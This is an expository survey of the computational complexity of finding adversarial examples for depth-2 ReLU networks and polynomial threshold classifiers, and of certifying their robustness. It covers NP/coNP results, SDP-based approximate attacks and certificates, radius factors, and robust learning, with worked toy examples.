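# Adversarial examples for depth-2 ReLU networks: the complexity of finding them and of certifying robustness

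## The network, the attack and the certificate as one optimization problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier puts it in a different class. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could make neural networks misclassify images they had classified correctly. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) lists later cases from speech recognition, malware detection and reading comprehension.

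Given a network and an input, an attacker wants to find such a change, while someone who relies on the network wants a proof that none exists. Testing cannot supply that proof, because there are infinitely many small changes and a search may miss one that works. Both tasks are hard in general even for networks with a single hidden layer, the simplest neural networks that are not just linear functions.

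### The network and its classifier

A depth-2 ReLU network takes a list x of n real numbers and returns one real number, the score:

f(x) = c + a₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₖ·max(0, wₖ·x + bₖ)

Each function max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ) is a hidden unit. It takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias) and replaces a negative result with zero. The function max(0, t) is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The k hidden units form the hidden layer, and the output is their sum with weights aᵢ, which can be positive or negative. A unit is active at x if wᵢ·x + bᵢ is positive, and the set of active units is the activation pattern of x. Among inputs that share a pattern, f is a linear function plus a constant, so the graph of f consists of flat pieces that meet along creases.

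The classifier is sgn f(x), where f(x) is the score and sgn(t) is +1 when t ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise, as Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan define it in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019). A score of zero counts as positive, which will matter below. The same theory covers networks that choose among many classes, which have one output per class and pick the largest. The difference between two outputs is itself a depth-2 network on the same hidden units, so one can test the predicted class against each other class in turn.

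Authors count layers differently. "Depth-2", "two-layer" and "one-hidden-layer" usually all mean the network above. Awasthi and colleagues use the first two terms interchangeably, and for Weng and colleagues an m-layer network has m − 1 hidden layers. But Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, also count the inputs and the output as layers, so the same network has three. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, warns students about this inconsistency. It is safest to check how many hidden layers a theorem allows.

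Fix an input x* and a budget δ > 0. The point x* + z is an adversarial example if sgn f(x* + z) ≠ sgn f(x*) and ‖z‖∞ ≤ δ, where ‖z‖∞, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any one coordinate. The permitted points form a cube of side 2δ around x*, though the literature calls it a ball. In experiments on handwritten digits, Awasthi and colleagues used 784 inputs (one per pixel) and 1,024 hidden units. In one setting δ was 0.3, so the attacker could shift every pixel at once by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

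This definition compares the network's output on the perturbed input with its output on x*. If the network misclassifies x*, a perturbation that corrects the mistake still counts as an adversarial example. Awasthi and colleagues note that their guarantees for finding adversarial examples also hold when the comparison is with the true label instead.

The robust radius of x* is the distance from x* to the nearest adversarial example. Weng and colleagues call it the minimum adversarial distortion.

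### One maximum for both tasks

Let y = sgn f(x*) be the predicted class. An attack has to push the score to the other side of zero, so flip the sign and maximize:

M(δ) = the maximum of −y·f(x* + z) over all z with ‖z‖∞ ≤ δ

If M(δ) is positive, any z that attains it is an attack. If M(δ) is negative, the score keeps its sign throughout the ball, so no attack exists. If M(δ) is zero, the answer depends on y, because a score of 0 counts as class +1. For y = +1, the lowest score in the ball is 0, so the network is robust. For y = −1, some point in the ball has score 0, so that point is an attack.

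Searching for an attack and certifying robustness are both ways to determine the sign of M(δ). Any allowed z with −y·f(x* + z) > 0 gives a positive lower bound on M(δ) and completes an attack, even if another z gives a larger value. A certificate needs a proven upper bound on M(δ), which can be loose as long as it is negative. Many certification methods get this bound from a relaxation, an easier optimization problem whose optimum is never below that of the original.

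M(δ) never decreases as δ grows, because a larger ball contains the smaller one, and the robust radius is the budget δ at which M(δ) crosses zero. Anyone who can determine the sign of M(δ) for each fixed budget can therefore find the radius by bisection, as Weng and colleagues point out.

### The triangle network

Here is a network small enough to solve by hand. It has three inputs,

f(z) = 3/2 − (|z₁ − z₂| + |z₂ − z₃| + |z₁ − z₃|),

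and the input under attack is x* = 0, so z is both the perturbation and the perturbed input. An absolute value is not a ReLU, but it is a sum of two: |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t). The three absolute values therefore take six hidden units, max(0, z₁ − z₂), max(0, z₂ − z₁) and so on, each with bias 0 and output weight −1. The name comes from the graph with three corners and an edge between every two of them. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, turn larger graphs into networks in the same way, with one pair of units per edge, when they prove that such problems are hard.

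At z = 0 the score is 3/2, so y = +1 and an attack has to make the bracket larger than 3/2. How large can the bracket get if no coordinate moves by more than r? Sort the three coordinates. The gap between the smallest and the largest is the sum of the two gaps between neighbours, so the bracket equals twice the difference between the largest and the smallest coordinate. That difference is at most 2r. The bracket is therefore at most 4r, and z = (r, −r, 0) attains it. Hence

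M(r) = 4r − 3/2,

which is positive exactly when r > 3/8. The robust radius is 3/8.

With a budget of 0.4, for instance, the point (0.4, −0.4, 0) has score 3/2 − 1.6 = −0.1 and is an adversarial example. At r = 3/8 itself the lowest score is 0, still class +1, so adversarial examples exist at distances as close to 3/8 as one likes but not at 3/8. (The "nearest" adversarial example in the definition of the radius is in this case a limit.)

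Each absolute value can reach 2r by itself, but the three cannot add up to 6r, because if z₁ and z₂ are at opposite ends of the interval from −r to r, z₃ cannot be opposite to both. This conflict is easy to resolve with three terms, but it makes the problem hard when there are thousands.

### Short proofs for attacks, none in sight for robustness

To show that a network is not robust at x*, it is enough to give an adversarial perturbation z, which anyone can check by computing f(x* + z) once. No comparable check exists for showing that the network is robust, since that claim concerns every point of the ball.

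Complexity theory describes this asymmetry using classes of yes-or-no questions. It counts an algorithm as efficient if the number of steps grows at most polynomially with the length of the input (here the network's weights, x* and δ, all written as fractions). P contains the questions that an efficient algorithm can answer. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check, and "is there an adversarial example within δ?" is in NP. coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. "Is the network robust within δ?" is in coNP because the answer is "no" exactly when there is an adversarial example within δ.

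The proof must be short as well as easy to check, but z is a list of real numbers, which might need any number of digits. Sälzer and Lange found that Katz and colleagues had not checked the proof's length in 2017, when they argued that a more general question about ReLU networks lies in NP. The proof can instead give the activation pattern, which takes one bit per hidden unit. Once the pattern is fixed, f is linear and the conditions on z are linear inequalities, so finding the best z is a linear program, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. In the triangle network, for example, the pattern for z₁ > z₂ > z₃ turns the score into 3/2 − 2(z₁ − z₃), which is smallest when z₁ = δ and z₃ = −δ. Linear programs with rational data also have optimal solutions with few digits, so a short z does exist.

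*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) applies the same argument to classifiers and concludes that the robustness question is in coNP for the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates). The argument does not carry over to Euclidean distance, because finitely many linear inequalities cannot describe a Euclidean ball.

Solving a linear program for each activation pattern can also prove robustness, but k hidden units can have up to 2ᵏ patterns, so the proof may be exponentially long in k.

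Is there some cleverer short proof? Probably not one that always works. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also lies in NP itself. A problem is coNP-complete when its complement, the same question with "yes" and "no" exchanged, is NP-complete. The results of Froese and colleagues imply that the search question is NP-complete, and the robustness question coNP-complete, already for depth-2 networks. So neither has an efficient algorithm unless P = NP. If every robust network had a short proof of its robustness, NP and coNP would be the same class, which few complexity theorists expect. (Papers often say that verification is "NP-complete", as Weng and colleagues do. Strictly, that describes the search for a counterexample.)

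All this concerns the worst case, and particular networks can have short proofs of robustness. The triangle network, for example, was shown in a few sentences to be robust within any budget up to 3/8. The asymmetry is in proofs, not running time, because a fast algorithm that always decided correctly whether an adversarial example exists would decide robustness just as fast, with its answers reversed.

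### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is an algorithm that takes f, x* and δ and answers "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if the network is robust whenever the verifier answers "robust", and complete if the verifier answers "robust" whenever the network is robust.

Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone. A verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound but certifies nothing. As Szász and colleagues observe, a verifier that runs an attack and answers "robust" whenever the attack fails is complete, since an attack can never succeed where no adversarial example exists. But it wrongly answers "robust" whenever the attack misses an adversarial example that does exist.

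A simple sound verifier for the triangle network bounds each absolute value separately by 2r, so that the bracket is at most 6r, and returns "robust" if 6r ≤ 3/2. This certifies every budget up to 1/4. Between 1/4 and 3/8 the network is still robust, but the bound is too loose to show it, so the verifier returns "unknown". Sound, incomplete verifiers for larger networks have the same kind of gap between the largest budget they certify and the largest at which the network is robust, and the size of this gap is the interesting quantity.

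In practice, a "complete verifier" is usually also sound and never returns "unknown". *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses the term this way, for a verifier that either proves robustness or returns a counterexample. Such a verifier decides an NP-complete question, so unless P = NP it cannot run in polynomial time on every network.

These definitions treat f as an exact function of real numbers, but computers evaluate it with rounding errors. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can equal 0 or 1 depending on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues used such effects to build networks that behave incorrectly on particular hardware or software even though the exact function appears harmless, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. The theory of depth-2 networks ignores this problem, so its certificates apply only to the exact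 f.

### The radius factor

Approximation is the natural fallback if exact answers are out of reach in general, but the usual kind, which stays inside the ball and accepts a value somewhat below the maximum, works badly here. In the triangle network with δ = 0.4, the bracket can reach 1.6. An algorithm that gets 90 percent of this, a bracket of 1.44, has a score of +0.06 and so finds no adversarial example, although one exists.

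Awasthi and colleagues keep the value and give way on the ball instead. For a radius factor γ ≥ 1, they ask for an algorithm that does one of two things:

- find an adversarial example within distance γδ of x*, or
- certify that no adversarial example lies within distance δ.

In the triangle example, the point (0.36, −0.36, 0) has a bracket of 1.44, which falls short of what an attack needs. Scaling the point by 10/9 makes up the shortfall with a slightly larger perturbation, (0.4, −0.4, 0), which is an attack.

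Their proposition reduces this task to optimization. Write g(z) = −y·f(x* + z), and suppose an efficient optimizer returns a point ẑ with

‖ẑ‖∞ ≤ γδ and g(ẑ) ≥ M(δ).

The point ẑ may lie up to γδ from the center of the ball of radius δ, but it must do at least as well as the best point inside the ball. Then there is an efficient algorithm for the relaxed task with the same γ.

The proof is short. Run the optimizer and compute the class of x* + ẑ. If that class differs from y, then x* + ẑ is an adversarial example within γδ and the algorithm returns it. Suppose instead that the class is still y. If y = +1, then f(x* + ẑ) ≥ 0, so g(ẑ) ≤ 0 and hence M(δ) ≤ 0. The score is then at least 0 everywhere in the ball of radius δ, and every point there has class +1. If y = −1, then f(x* + ẑ) < 0, so g(ẑ) < 0 and M(δ) < 0, and every point there has class −1. Either way no adversarial example lies within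 δ, and the algorithm can say so. ∎

The published proof covers only strictly positive and strictly negative values of g. Checking the class of x* + ẑ also covers the case where g is zero. Awasthi and colleagues state the result separately for polynomials and for depth-2 networks, but the argument requires only that we can evaluate f.

The optimizer must achieve g(ẑ) ≥ M(δ), even though the proof uses only a sign, because the constant c in the network can be anything. If an optimizer falls short of the maximum, some choice of c puts the maximum just above zero and the value it finds below zero, so the optimizer misses an attack that exists. The certificate comes entirely from the optimizer's guarantee, since an ordinary attack that gives up can return the same failed perturbation ẑ.

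Let ρ be the robust radius. In the relaxed task, the algorithm must produce an attack if δ > ρ, because an adversarial example lies within the budget and a certificate would be false. It must certify if γδ < ρ, because no adversarial example lies within radius γδ. Otherwise, either answer is correct. For the triangle network with δ = 0.3 and γ = 4/3, for example, the algorithm may certify the ball of radius 0.3 or return (0.4, −0.4, 0).

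Bisection on δ then determines ρ to within a factor of about γ. For methods that return only a safe radius r and no attack, Weng and colleagues use a closely related measure, the ratio ρ/r, which they call the approximation ratio. At γ = 1 the relaxed task is the exact one, so it is NP-hard. That alone doesn't determine whether the task is NP-hard at γ = 2, or even at γ = 1.01.

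## Polynomial threshold functions: what can be found and certified

A polynomial threshold function (PTF) is a classifier sgn f(x) whose score f is a polynomial in the n inputs. Its degree is the degree of f. Budgets, certificates and radius factors mean the same for PTFs as for networks, and the reduction from attacking to maximizing also applies. For degrees 1 and 2, researchers know almost exactly the smallest radius factor γ that an efficient algorithm can achieve. For general polynomials of degree 4 or more, no efficient algorithm can achieve any γ unless P = NP.

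### Degree 1: a formula

If f(x) = b·x + c, a perturbation z changes the score by b·z, wherever x* lies. The coordinates do not interact, so the attacker moves each one by the full budget in the direction that hurts:

zᵢ = −y·δ·sgn(bᵢ)

This moves the score towards the wrong class by δ times ‖b‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. So M(δ) = δ‖b‖₁ − |f(x*)|, and the robust radius is |f(x*)|/‖b‖₁. Awasthi and colleagues state this as a deterministic linear-time algorithm with γ = 1.

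The formula also shows why having many input coordinates makes a classifier fragile. With 784 pixels and a weight of ±0.01 on each, ‖b‖₁ is 7.84, so changing each pixel by at most 0.13 is enough to flip the sign of a score of 1.

### Degree 2: the exact problem

For a quadratic f, substitute x* + z and multiply by −y. The attacker then has to maximize

g(z) = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢzᵢ + c, with c = −|f(x*)|,

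over the cube ‖z‖∞ ≤ δ, where A is a symmetric matrix. The best value of one coordinate now depends on the others. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, since it includes the maximum cut problem: split the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them.

The problem gets easier only when the polynomial is very sparse. Its sparsity can be described by a graph with one vertex per input and an edge between i and j whenever Aᵢⱼ ≠ 0. *Treewidth and the complexity of box-constrained quadratic programs* (Del Pia and Khajavirad, 2026) proves that the exact optimum can be found in O(n²) arithmetic operations if this graph has no cycles, which means treewidth at most one. It also proves that the problem is already NP-hard for graphs of treewidth two, even with small integer coefficients. If the attacker could use only the corners of the cube, the problem would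 be solvable in polynomial time for any fixed treewidth. A coordinate with Aᵢᵢ ≥ 0 can always be set to −δ or δ without loss, so the difficulty comes from coordinates with Aᵢᵢ < 0, whose best value can lie strictly in between.

### Degree 2: an approximate attack

Awasthi and colleagues gave an algorithm for every quadratic, with a radius factor of O(√log n), that is, at most a constant times √log n. It replaces each number zᵢ with a vector uᵢ, adds one more vector u₀, and solves

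maximize Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩ + Σᵢ bᵢ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩ + c subject to ‖uᵢ‖ ≤ δ for i = 1, …, n and ‖u₀‖ = 1,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and ‖ ‖ the ordinary length. This is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem that standard methods solve to any accuracy in polynomial time. Call its optimum S(δ). Any allowed perturbation z gives a solution uᵢ = zᵢu₀ with the same value, so S(δ) ≥ M(δ). If S(δ) is negative, it certifies that the classifier is robust within δ.

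The linear term requires the vector u₀, which fixes which direction counts as positive. Without u₀, the program would depend only on inner products among the uᵢ. These stay the same if every uᵢ changes sign, whereas bᵢzᵢ changes sign with zᵢ.

If S(δ) is not negative, the algorithm has to turn the vectors back into numbers. Write uᵢ = mᵢu₀ + vᵢ, where mᵢ = ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩ and vᵢ is perpendicular to u₀. Draw a random vector ζ whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, and set

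ẑᵢ = mᵢ + ⟨vᵢ, ζ⟩.

The average of ẑᵢ is mᵢ, because ⟨vᵢ, ζ⟩ averages to zero. The average of ẑᵢẑⱼ is mᵢmⱼ + ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, which equals ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩, including when i = j. Since g has degree at most 2, the average of g(ẑ) equals S(δ). So rounding loses no value on average, and the average is at least M(δ).

The cost is that ẑ can leave the cube. Each |mᵢ| is at most δ, and ⟨vᵢ, ζ⟩ is Gaussian with standard deviation at most δ. A Gaussian exceeds √(6 log n) standard deviations, in either direction, with probability at most 2/n³ (log is the natural logarithm). Adding up these probabilities over the n coordinates shows that

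‖ẑ‖∞ ≤ (1 + √(6 log n))·δ

except with probability 2/n². For 784 inputs the bound is about 7.3δ.

By a standard inequality called hypercontractivity, a quadratic polynomial in Gaussian variables reaches its average with at least some fixed probability that does not depend on n or on the coefficients. This rules out the case where a few enormous values raise the average and almost every draw falls below it. So each draw has at least a constant probability of giving g(ẑ) ≥ S(δ) within the radius above. Repeating the draw O(log(1/η)) times and keeping the best result reduces the chance of failure to η.

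Chance affects only the attack. A negative S(δ) is a proof whatever the draws do.

### A quadratic triangle

The triangle network has a natural quadratic counterpart, with squares in place of absolute values:

f(z) = 2 − [(z₁ − z₂)² + (z₂ − z₃)² + (z₁ − z₃)²],

again attacked at x* = 0. Multiplying out shows that the bracket equals

3(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²) − (z₁ + z₂ + z₃)².

On the cube of radius r, the bracket is largest at a corner, where every coordinate is r or −r. The first part is then 9r². The three coordinates sum to ±r or ±3r, so the square of their sum is at least r², and the maximum of the bracket is 9r² − r² = 8r². The robust radius is therefore 1/2.

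The same identity holds for vectors, with squared lengths in place of squares. But three vectors of length r can sum to zero if they lie at 120° to each other in a plane, so the SDP reaches 9r². It certifies robustness only up to r = √2/3, about 0.471.

At a budget of 0.48, between the two radii, the classifier is robust, but S(0.48) = 9 × 0.48² − 2 ≈ 0.07, so there is no certificate and the algorithm starts rounding. Because there is no linear term, the three vectors can lie perpendicular to u₀, with all the mᵢ equal to zero. A single draw reaches the average with probability 1/e, about 37 percent. One possible result is (0.59, 0, −0.59), whose bracket is 2.09. This point is an adversarial example at about 1.23 times the budget, which the relaxed task allows.

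The linear term disappears here only because of the choice of x*. For the same classifier at x* = (0.2, −0.2, 0), the attacker's polynomial is the bracket plus 1.2(z₁ − z₂) − 1.76. An attack algorithm must work at any input, so it has to handle linear terms even when f has none.

### Why √log n is hard to beat

Quadratic Programming here means only the problem of maximizing p(x) = Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, summed over pairs i < j, when every xᵢ is 1 or −1. An algorithm approximates it within a factor α if it always finds a value of at least 1/α times the maximum. Awasthi and colleagues observe that a radius factor of order γ for such polynomials is equivalent to an approximation factor of order γ².

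The reason is that p(tz) = t²p(z). Given the classifier with score s − p(z), the point z = 0 and budget 1, an algorithm with radius factor γ either certifies that p never exceeds s on the cube or finds a point ẑ with ‖ẑ‖∞ ≤ γ and p(ẑ) > s. In the second case, ẑ/γ lies in the cube and p(ẑ/γ) > s/γ². Because p is linear in each coordinate, one can then move the coordinates to ±1 one at a time without lowering p. Bisection on s thus approximates the maximum within a factor of about γ². Conversely, multiplying an α-approximate solution by √α gives a point within radius √α where p is at least its maximum over the cube.

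The best known approximation factor for Quadratic Programming is O(log n). According to *On Non-Approximability for Quadratic Programs* (Arora, Berger and colleagues, 2005), Nesterov and Nemirovski independently found algorithms that achieve it, and Charikar and Wirth later rediscovered the result while working on clustering. *Symmetric Grothendieck inequality* (2020) quotes an explicit version: for a quadratic form on the cube, the SDP value is at most 2 log(2n) times the true maximum. With 784 inputs, this factor is 14.7. For a classifier whose g is a quadratic form plus a constant, the SDP's certified radius is therefore within a factor of √14.7, about 3.8, of the robust radius.

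Arora and colleagues showed that, for some constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates Quadratic Programming within a factor of (log n)ᶜ, and therefore none does so within a constant factor, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm running in time about n to the power (log n)³. They started from label cover, which asks for labels on the vertices of a graph that satisfy a constraint on every edge, and encoded each label in a block of ±1 variables. The quadratic form rewards satisfied constraints and heavily penalizes blocks that do not encode a label. Quadratic Programming is much harder to approximate than the maximum cut problem because these penalties need coefficients of both signs, which maximum cut does not have.

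The exponent c came directly from known results on label cover, and Arora and colleagues pointed out that an exponent of 1 there would settle the question. Khot and Safra reached 1/6. *Near Optimal Alphabet-Soundness Tradeoff PCPs* (Minzer and Zheng, 2024) raised it to 1 − o(1), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. For degree-2 PTFs, this rules out any radius factor below (log n)^(1/2 − o(1)), unless every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm (one whose running time is n to a power of log n). The algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues is therefore close to the best possible. When they published it in 2019, the known hardness for the radius factor was only about (log n)^(1/12).

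The SDP also has a limit that holds without any complexity assumption. Arora and colleagues constructed quadratic forms for which the SDP value exceeds the true maximum by a factor of order log n/log log n. On those forms, the certified radius is far smaller than the robust radius, however much time one spends on rounding. However, if the variables fall into two groups and every term multiplies one variable from each, Grothendieck's inequality puts the SDP value within a constant factor of the maximum.

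### Degree 2 with a Euclidean budget

A quadratic g can be maximized in polynomial time if the budget limits the Euclidean length ‖z‖₂ instead of the largest coordinate. This is the trust-region problem, which trust-region methods in optimization solve at every step. *A survey of hidden convex optimization* (Xia, 2019) gives two reasons why polynomial time is enough, one of which leads to an attack and the other to a certificate.

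For the attack, rotate the coordinates so that the products zᵢzⱼ disappear. A symmetric matrix always allows this, and a rotation leaves the ball unchanged. In the new coordinates w,

g = Σᵢ (λᵢwᵢ² + βᵢwᵢ) + c,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of A and the βᵢ are the rotated linear coefficients. The attacker should give wᵢ the same sign as βᵢ, since the other terms and the budget depend only on wᵢ². Now write sᵢ for wᵢ². The problem becomes

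maximize Σᵢ (λᵢsᵢ + |βᵢ|√sᵢ) + c subject to sᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ sᵢ ≤ δ².

This objective is concave whatever the signs of the λᵢ, so standard methods find its maximum. The trick fails for the cube because a rotation tilts it, and the limits on the zᵢ do not turn into limits on the sᵢ.

The certificate comes from a classical theorem called the S-lemma. Suppose one wants to prove that g(z) ≤ v throughout the ball. It is clearly enough to find a number λ ≥ 0 such that

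v − g(z) ≥ λ(δ² − ‖z‖₂²) for every z,

because the right-hand side is at least 0 inside the ball. According to the S-lemma, such a λ exists whenever the bound is true. Checking a given λ means checking that a quadratic polynomial is never negative, or equivalently that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalue. The smallest provable v is then the optimum of a small SDP, and it equals the true maximum. So γ = 1, up to numerical accuracy.

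For the quadratic triangle, λ = 3 works:

3r² − bracket = 3(r² − ‖z‖₂²) + (z₁ + z₂ + z₃)².

On the ball of radius r, the bracket is at most 3r², with equality at points of norm r whose coordinates sum to zero, so the Euclidean robust radius is √(2/3), about 0.82. The cube has three constraints, zᵢ² ≤ r², each with its own multiplier. Setting all three multipliers to 3 proves a bound of 9r², which is again the SDP value, but the true maximum is 8r². This gap is possible because the S-lemma guarantees exactness only for a single constraint, and the n-dimensional cube has n.

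### Degree 3 and above

For quartics, the relaxed task can be hard at every radius factor γ. Take a symmetric matrix A and the score f(z) = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼzᵢ²zⱼ², attacked at z = 0. The score there is 0, which counts as class +1, so any z with f(z) < 0 is an adversarial example. Since f(tz) = t⁴f(z), such points exist either at every positive distance from 0 or not at all. An algorithm for the relaxed task must decide which, however large γ is. This means deciding whether A is copositive, that is, whether xᵀAx ≥ 0 for every vector x without negative entries, and Xia lists this among the hard problems. The argument holds for any norm, and adding a tiny positive constant to f avoids relying on a score of exactly zero.

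Positive results are therefore limited to special polynomials, mostly homogeneous ones, whose terms all have the same degree d. Scaling the input of a homogeneous polynomial by t multiplies its value by t^d, so approximating the value within a factor α gives an approximation of the radius within a factor α^(1/d).

For homogeneous cubics on the cube in which no variable appears squared, Khot and Naor gave an O(√(n/log n))-approximation algorithm in 2008, which corresponds to a radius factor of order (n/log n)^(1/6). Their algorithm searches for a good point but proves no upper bound, so on its own it gives attacks without certificates. In *New SDP Roundings and Certifiable Approximation for Cubic Optimization* (2023), Hsieh, Kothari and colleagues gave a certificate with the same factor. They first reduce to polynomials of the form Σᵢ xᵢqᵢ(y, w), where x, y and w are separate groups of variables,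 and lose only a constant factor. For fixed y and w, the best choice is xᵢ = sgn qᵢ(y, w). Each qᵢ is bilinear in y and w, so they can round y and w using Grothendieck's inequality. Their new step is to adjust the SDP solution before rounding so that enough of its value is preserved.

It is unclear how far this is from optimal. On some random cubics, SDPs of this type overestimate the maximum by a factor of about n^(1/4), so their certificates cannot be very tight. For algorithms in general, *Weak Decoupling, Polynomial Folds, and Approximate Optimization over the Sphere* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2016) cites a theorem of Håstad and Venkatesh for cubic polynomials on the cube. The theorem rules out an approximation factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) for every ε > 0, unless NP has quasi-polynomial algorithms. This factor grows faster than any power of log n, so cubics are harder than quadratics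 under this assumption. Hsieh and colleagues note that if one assumes only P ≠ NP, the known results for homogeneous cubics rule out only constant factors.

Maximizing a polynomial exactly over the Euclidean sphere is NP-hard for degree 3 and higher. Nesterov showed that the maximum of a homogeneous cubic can encode the size of the largest independent set in a graph (a set of vertices with no edges between them). Bhattiprolu and colleagues approximate the largest absolute value of a homogeneous polynomial of degree d within a factor of order (n/q)^(d/2−1) in time n^O(q), so more computation gives a better factor. In polynomial time, this gives a radius factor of about n^(1/2−1/d), which is n^(1/6) for cubics and n^(1/4) for quartics. When d is odd, the largest absolute value equals the maximum, since replacing z with −z flips the sign of the polynomial. When d is even, the value that is largest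 in absolute terms may have the wrong sign for an attack.

Homogeneous polynomials are not enough for attacks, however. Moving the origin to x* creates terms of every lower degree, as it did for the quadratic triangle, and scaling z by t then multiplies terms of different degrees by different powers of t. A larger radius may therefore increase the terms that work against the attack more than those that help it.

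A standard trick makes a polynomial homogeneous by multiplying its lower-degree terms by powers of an extra variable t that stands for 1. In the quadratic algorithm, u₀ serves as this variable, and the trick works because the rounding leaves the extra coordinate at exactly 1 while the others grow. For cubics, an algorithm for the cube may choose t = −1, and the homogeneous polynomial then equals −g(−z), which need not be a value of g. Hsieh and colleagues ran into the problem of lower-degree terms in 3SAT, where the fraction of satisfied clauses is 7/8 plus a cubic polynomial that also has terms of degrees 1 and 2. They could control these terms only for satisfiable formulas.

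Gaussian rounding does not extend to the cubic case either. For any solution of the quadratic SDP, some Gaussian vector has exactly the prescribed averages of ẑᵢ and ẑᵢẑⱼ. A cubic SDP also prescribes averages of triple products. In a Gaussian vector, the first two kinds of average determine the averages of triple products, so these may differ from the prescribed values. There may be no random vector of any kind that matches the SDP solution.

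Sum-of-squares certificates work for all polynomials. Such a certificate proves a bound on the cube by writing the difference between the bound and the polynomial in terms of squares of polynomials, and allowing a higher degree r makes the bound tighter. *Squared polynomial approximation kernels for the hypercube* (2026) proves that the error shrinks like (log r)³/r² for a fixed polynomial, homogeneous or not. But the theorem applies only once r/log₂ r exceeds a constant times n²d². With the constant at its stated bound of 540, the theorem requires r above ten million for a cubic in ten variables, which is far too large for any computer. The error is also additive, so it does not give a radius factor. Sparsity helps less than it does for quadratics, since Del Pia and Khajavirad show that exact optimization of quartics on the cube is NP-hard even when the interaction graph is a single path.

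### Learning a robust classifier

So far the classifier has been fixed. Awasthi and colleagues also use the attack to learn a robust PTF from labeled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). They assume that some PTF of the given degree classifies every example correctly throughout the ball of radius δ around it, and look for a PTF g with

yᵢ·g(xᵢ + z) > 0 for every example i and every z with ‖z‖∞ ≤ δ.

At a fixed point xᵢ + z, the value of g is a linear function of g's coefficients, whatever its degree. Each condition is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown coefficients, and the set of solutions is convex. There are infinitely many inequalities, but the ellipsoid method, a classical algorithm for convex problems, needs only a separation oracle. This is a procedure that takes a candidate g and either accepts it or returns an inequality that g violates. An attack on g is such a procedure, because an adversarial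 example xᵢ + z gives a violated inequality.

The method runs an attack with radius factor γ at budget δ/γ. Every adversarial example the attack returns lies within δ of the original input, so the true robust classifier satisfies the corresponding inequality and the method never discards it. When the attack finds nothing more, the current g is robust within δ/γ on every training example. With enough training examples (the number grows with nᵈ and 1/ε), g also has an error of at most ε on new inputs perturbed by up to δ/γ. The factor γ is 1 for degree 1 and O(√log n) for degree 2.

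For degree 2, the loss is again almost unavoidable. Awasthi and colleagues prove that robust learning is NP-hard for any γ that grows more slowly than √α, where α is the factor within which Quadratic Programming is hard to approximate. With Minzer and Zheng's value for α, the threshold is (log n)^(1/2 − o(1)), under their assumption about quasi-polynomial algorithms. The proof constructs on the order of n² labeled points that force every correct quadratic to be close to one that is hard to certify. Without enough points, a learner could choose a different PTF. With a single example, for instance, a constant classifier is perfectly robust. Without perturbations, a polynomial-time algorithm learns PTFs of any fixed degree. If the learner must achieve γ = 1, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even an error just below 1/4, unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently.

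The same approach does not work for depth-2 ReLU networks, even with a perfect attack, because their score is not linear in the weights and the set of good weights is not convex. For example, with one input x and the score max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x) − 1/2, the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give |x| − 1/2, which correctly puts x = 1 in class +1. Their average, (0, 0), gives −1/2 everywhere and gets that point wrong. The ellipsoid method cannot shrink such a set with linear inequalities without risking losing good networks.

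Networks with quadratic activations instead of ReLUs avoid the problem because their score is a degree-2 polynomial whose coefficients one can optimize over. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) turns robust training of these networks into a semidefinite program (SDP) and recovers a globally optimal network from the solution if the hidden layer is wide enough.

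## What makes the network's problem hard: units that help and units that oppose the attack

Finding the optimal attack on a quadratic classifier is hard because its coordinates interact. In a depth-2 ReLU network, the difficulty depends on the signs of the output weights. If every hidden unit opposes the attack, finding the best perturbation is a linear program. If every unit helps the attack, solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, but in some cases an efficient algorithm comes within a constant factor of the optimum. Most networks have units of both kinds, so neither method applies.

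### The split

The attacker maximizes g(z) = −y·f(x* + z) over ‖z‖∞ ≤ δ. Write tᵢ(z) = wᵢ·(x* + z) + bᵢ for the number that hidden unit i compares with zero. Then

g(z) = −yc + Σᵢ (−yaᵢ)·max(0, tᵢ(z)).

A unit is helping if −yaᵢ is positive and opposing if it is negative. Let H(z) be the sum of |aᵢ|·max(0, tᵢ(z)) over the helping units, and O(z) the same sum over the opposing units. Then

g(z) = H(z) − O(z) − yc.

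A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points, and concave if it never falls below. Each max(0, tᵢ(z)) is convex, and so are H and O, which makes g a convex function minus a convex function. Awasthi and colleagues write this with absolute values, using max(0, t) = (|t| + t)/2:

g(z) = ‖Az + c₂‖₁ − ‖Bz + β‖₁ + c₁·z + c₀.
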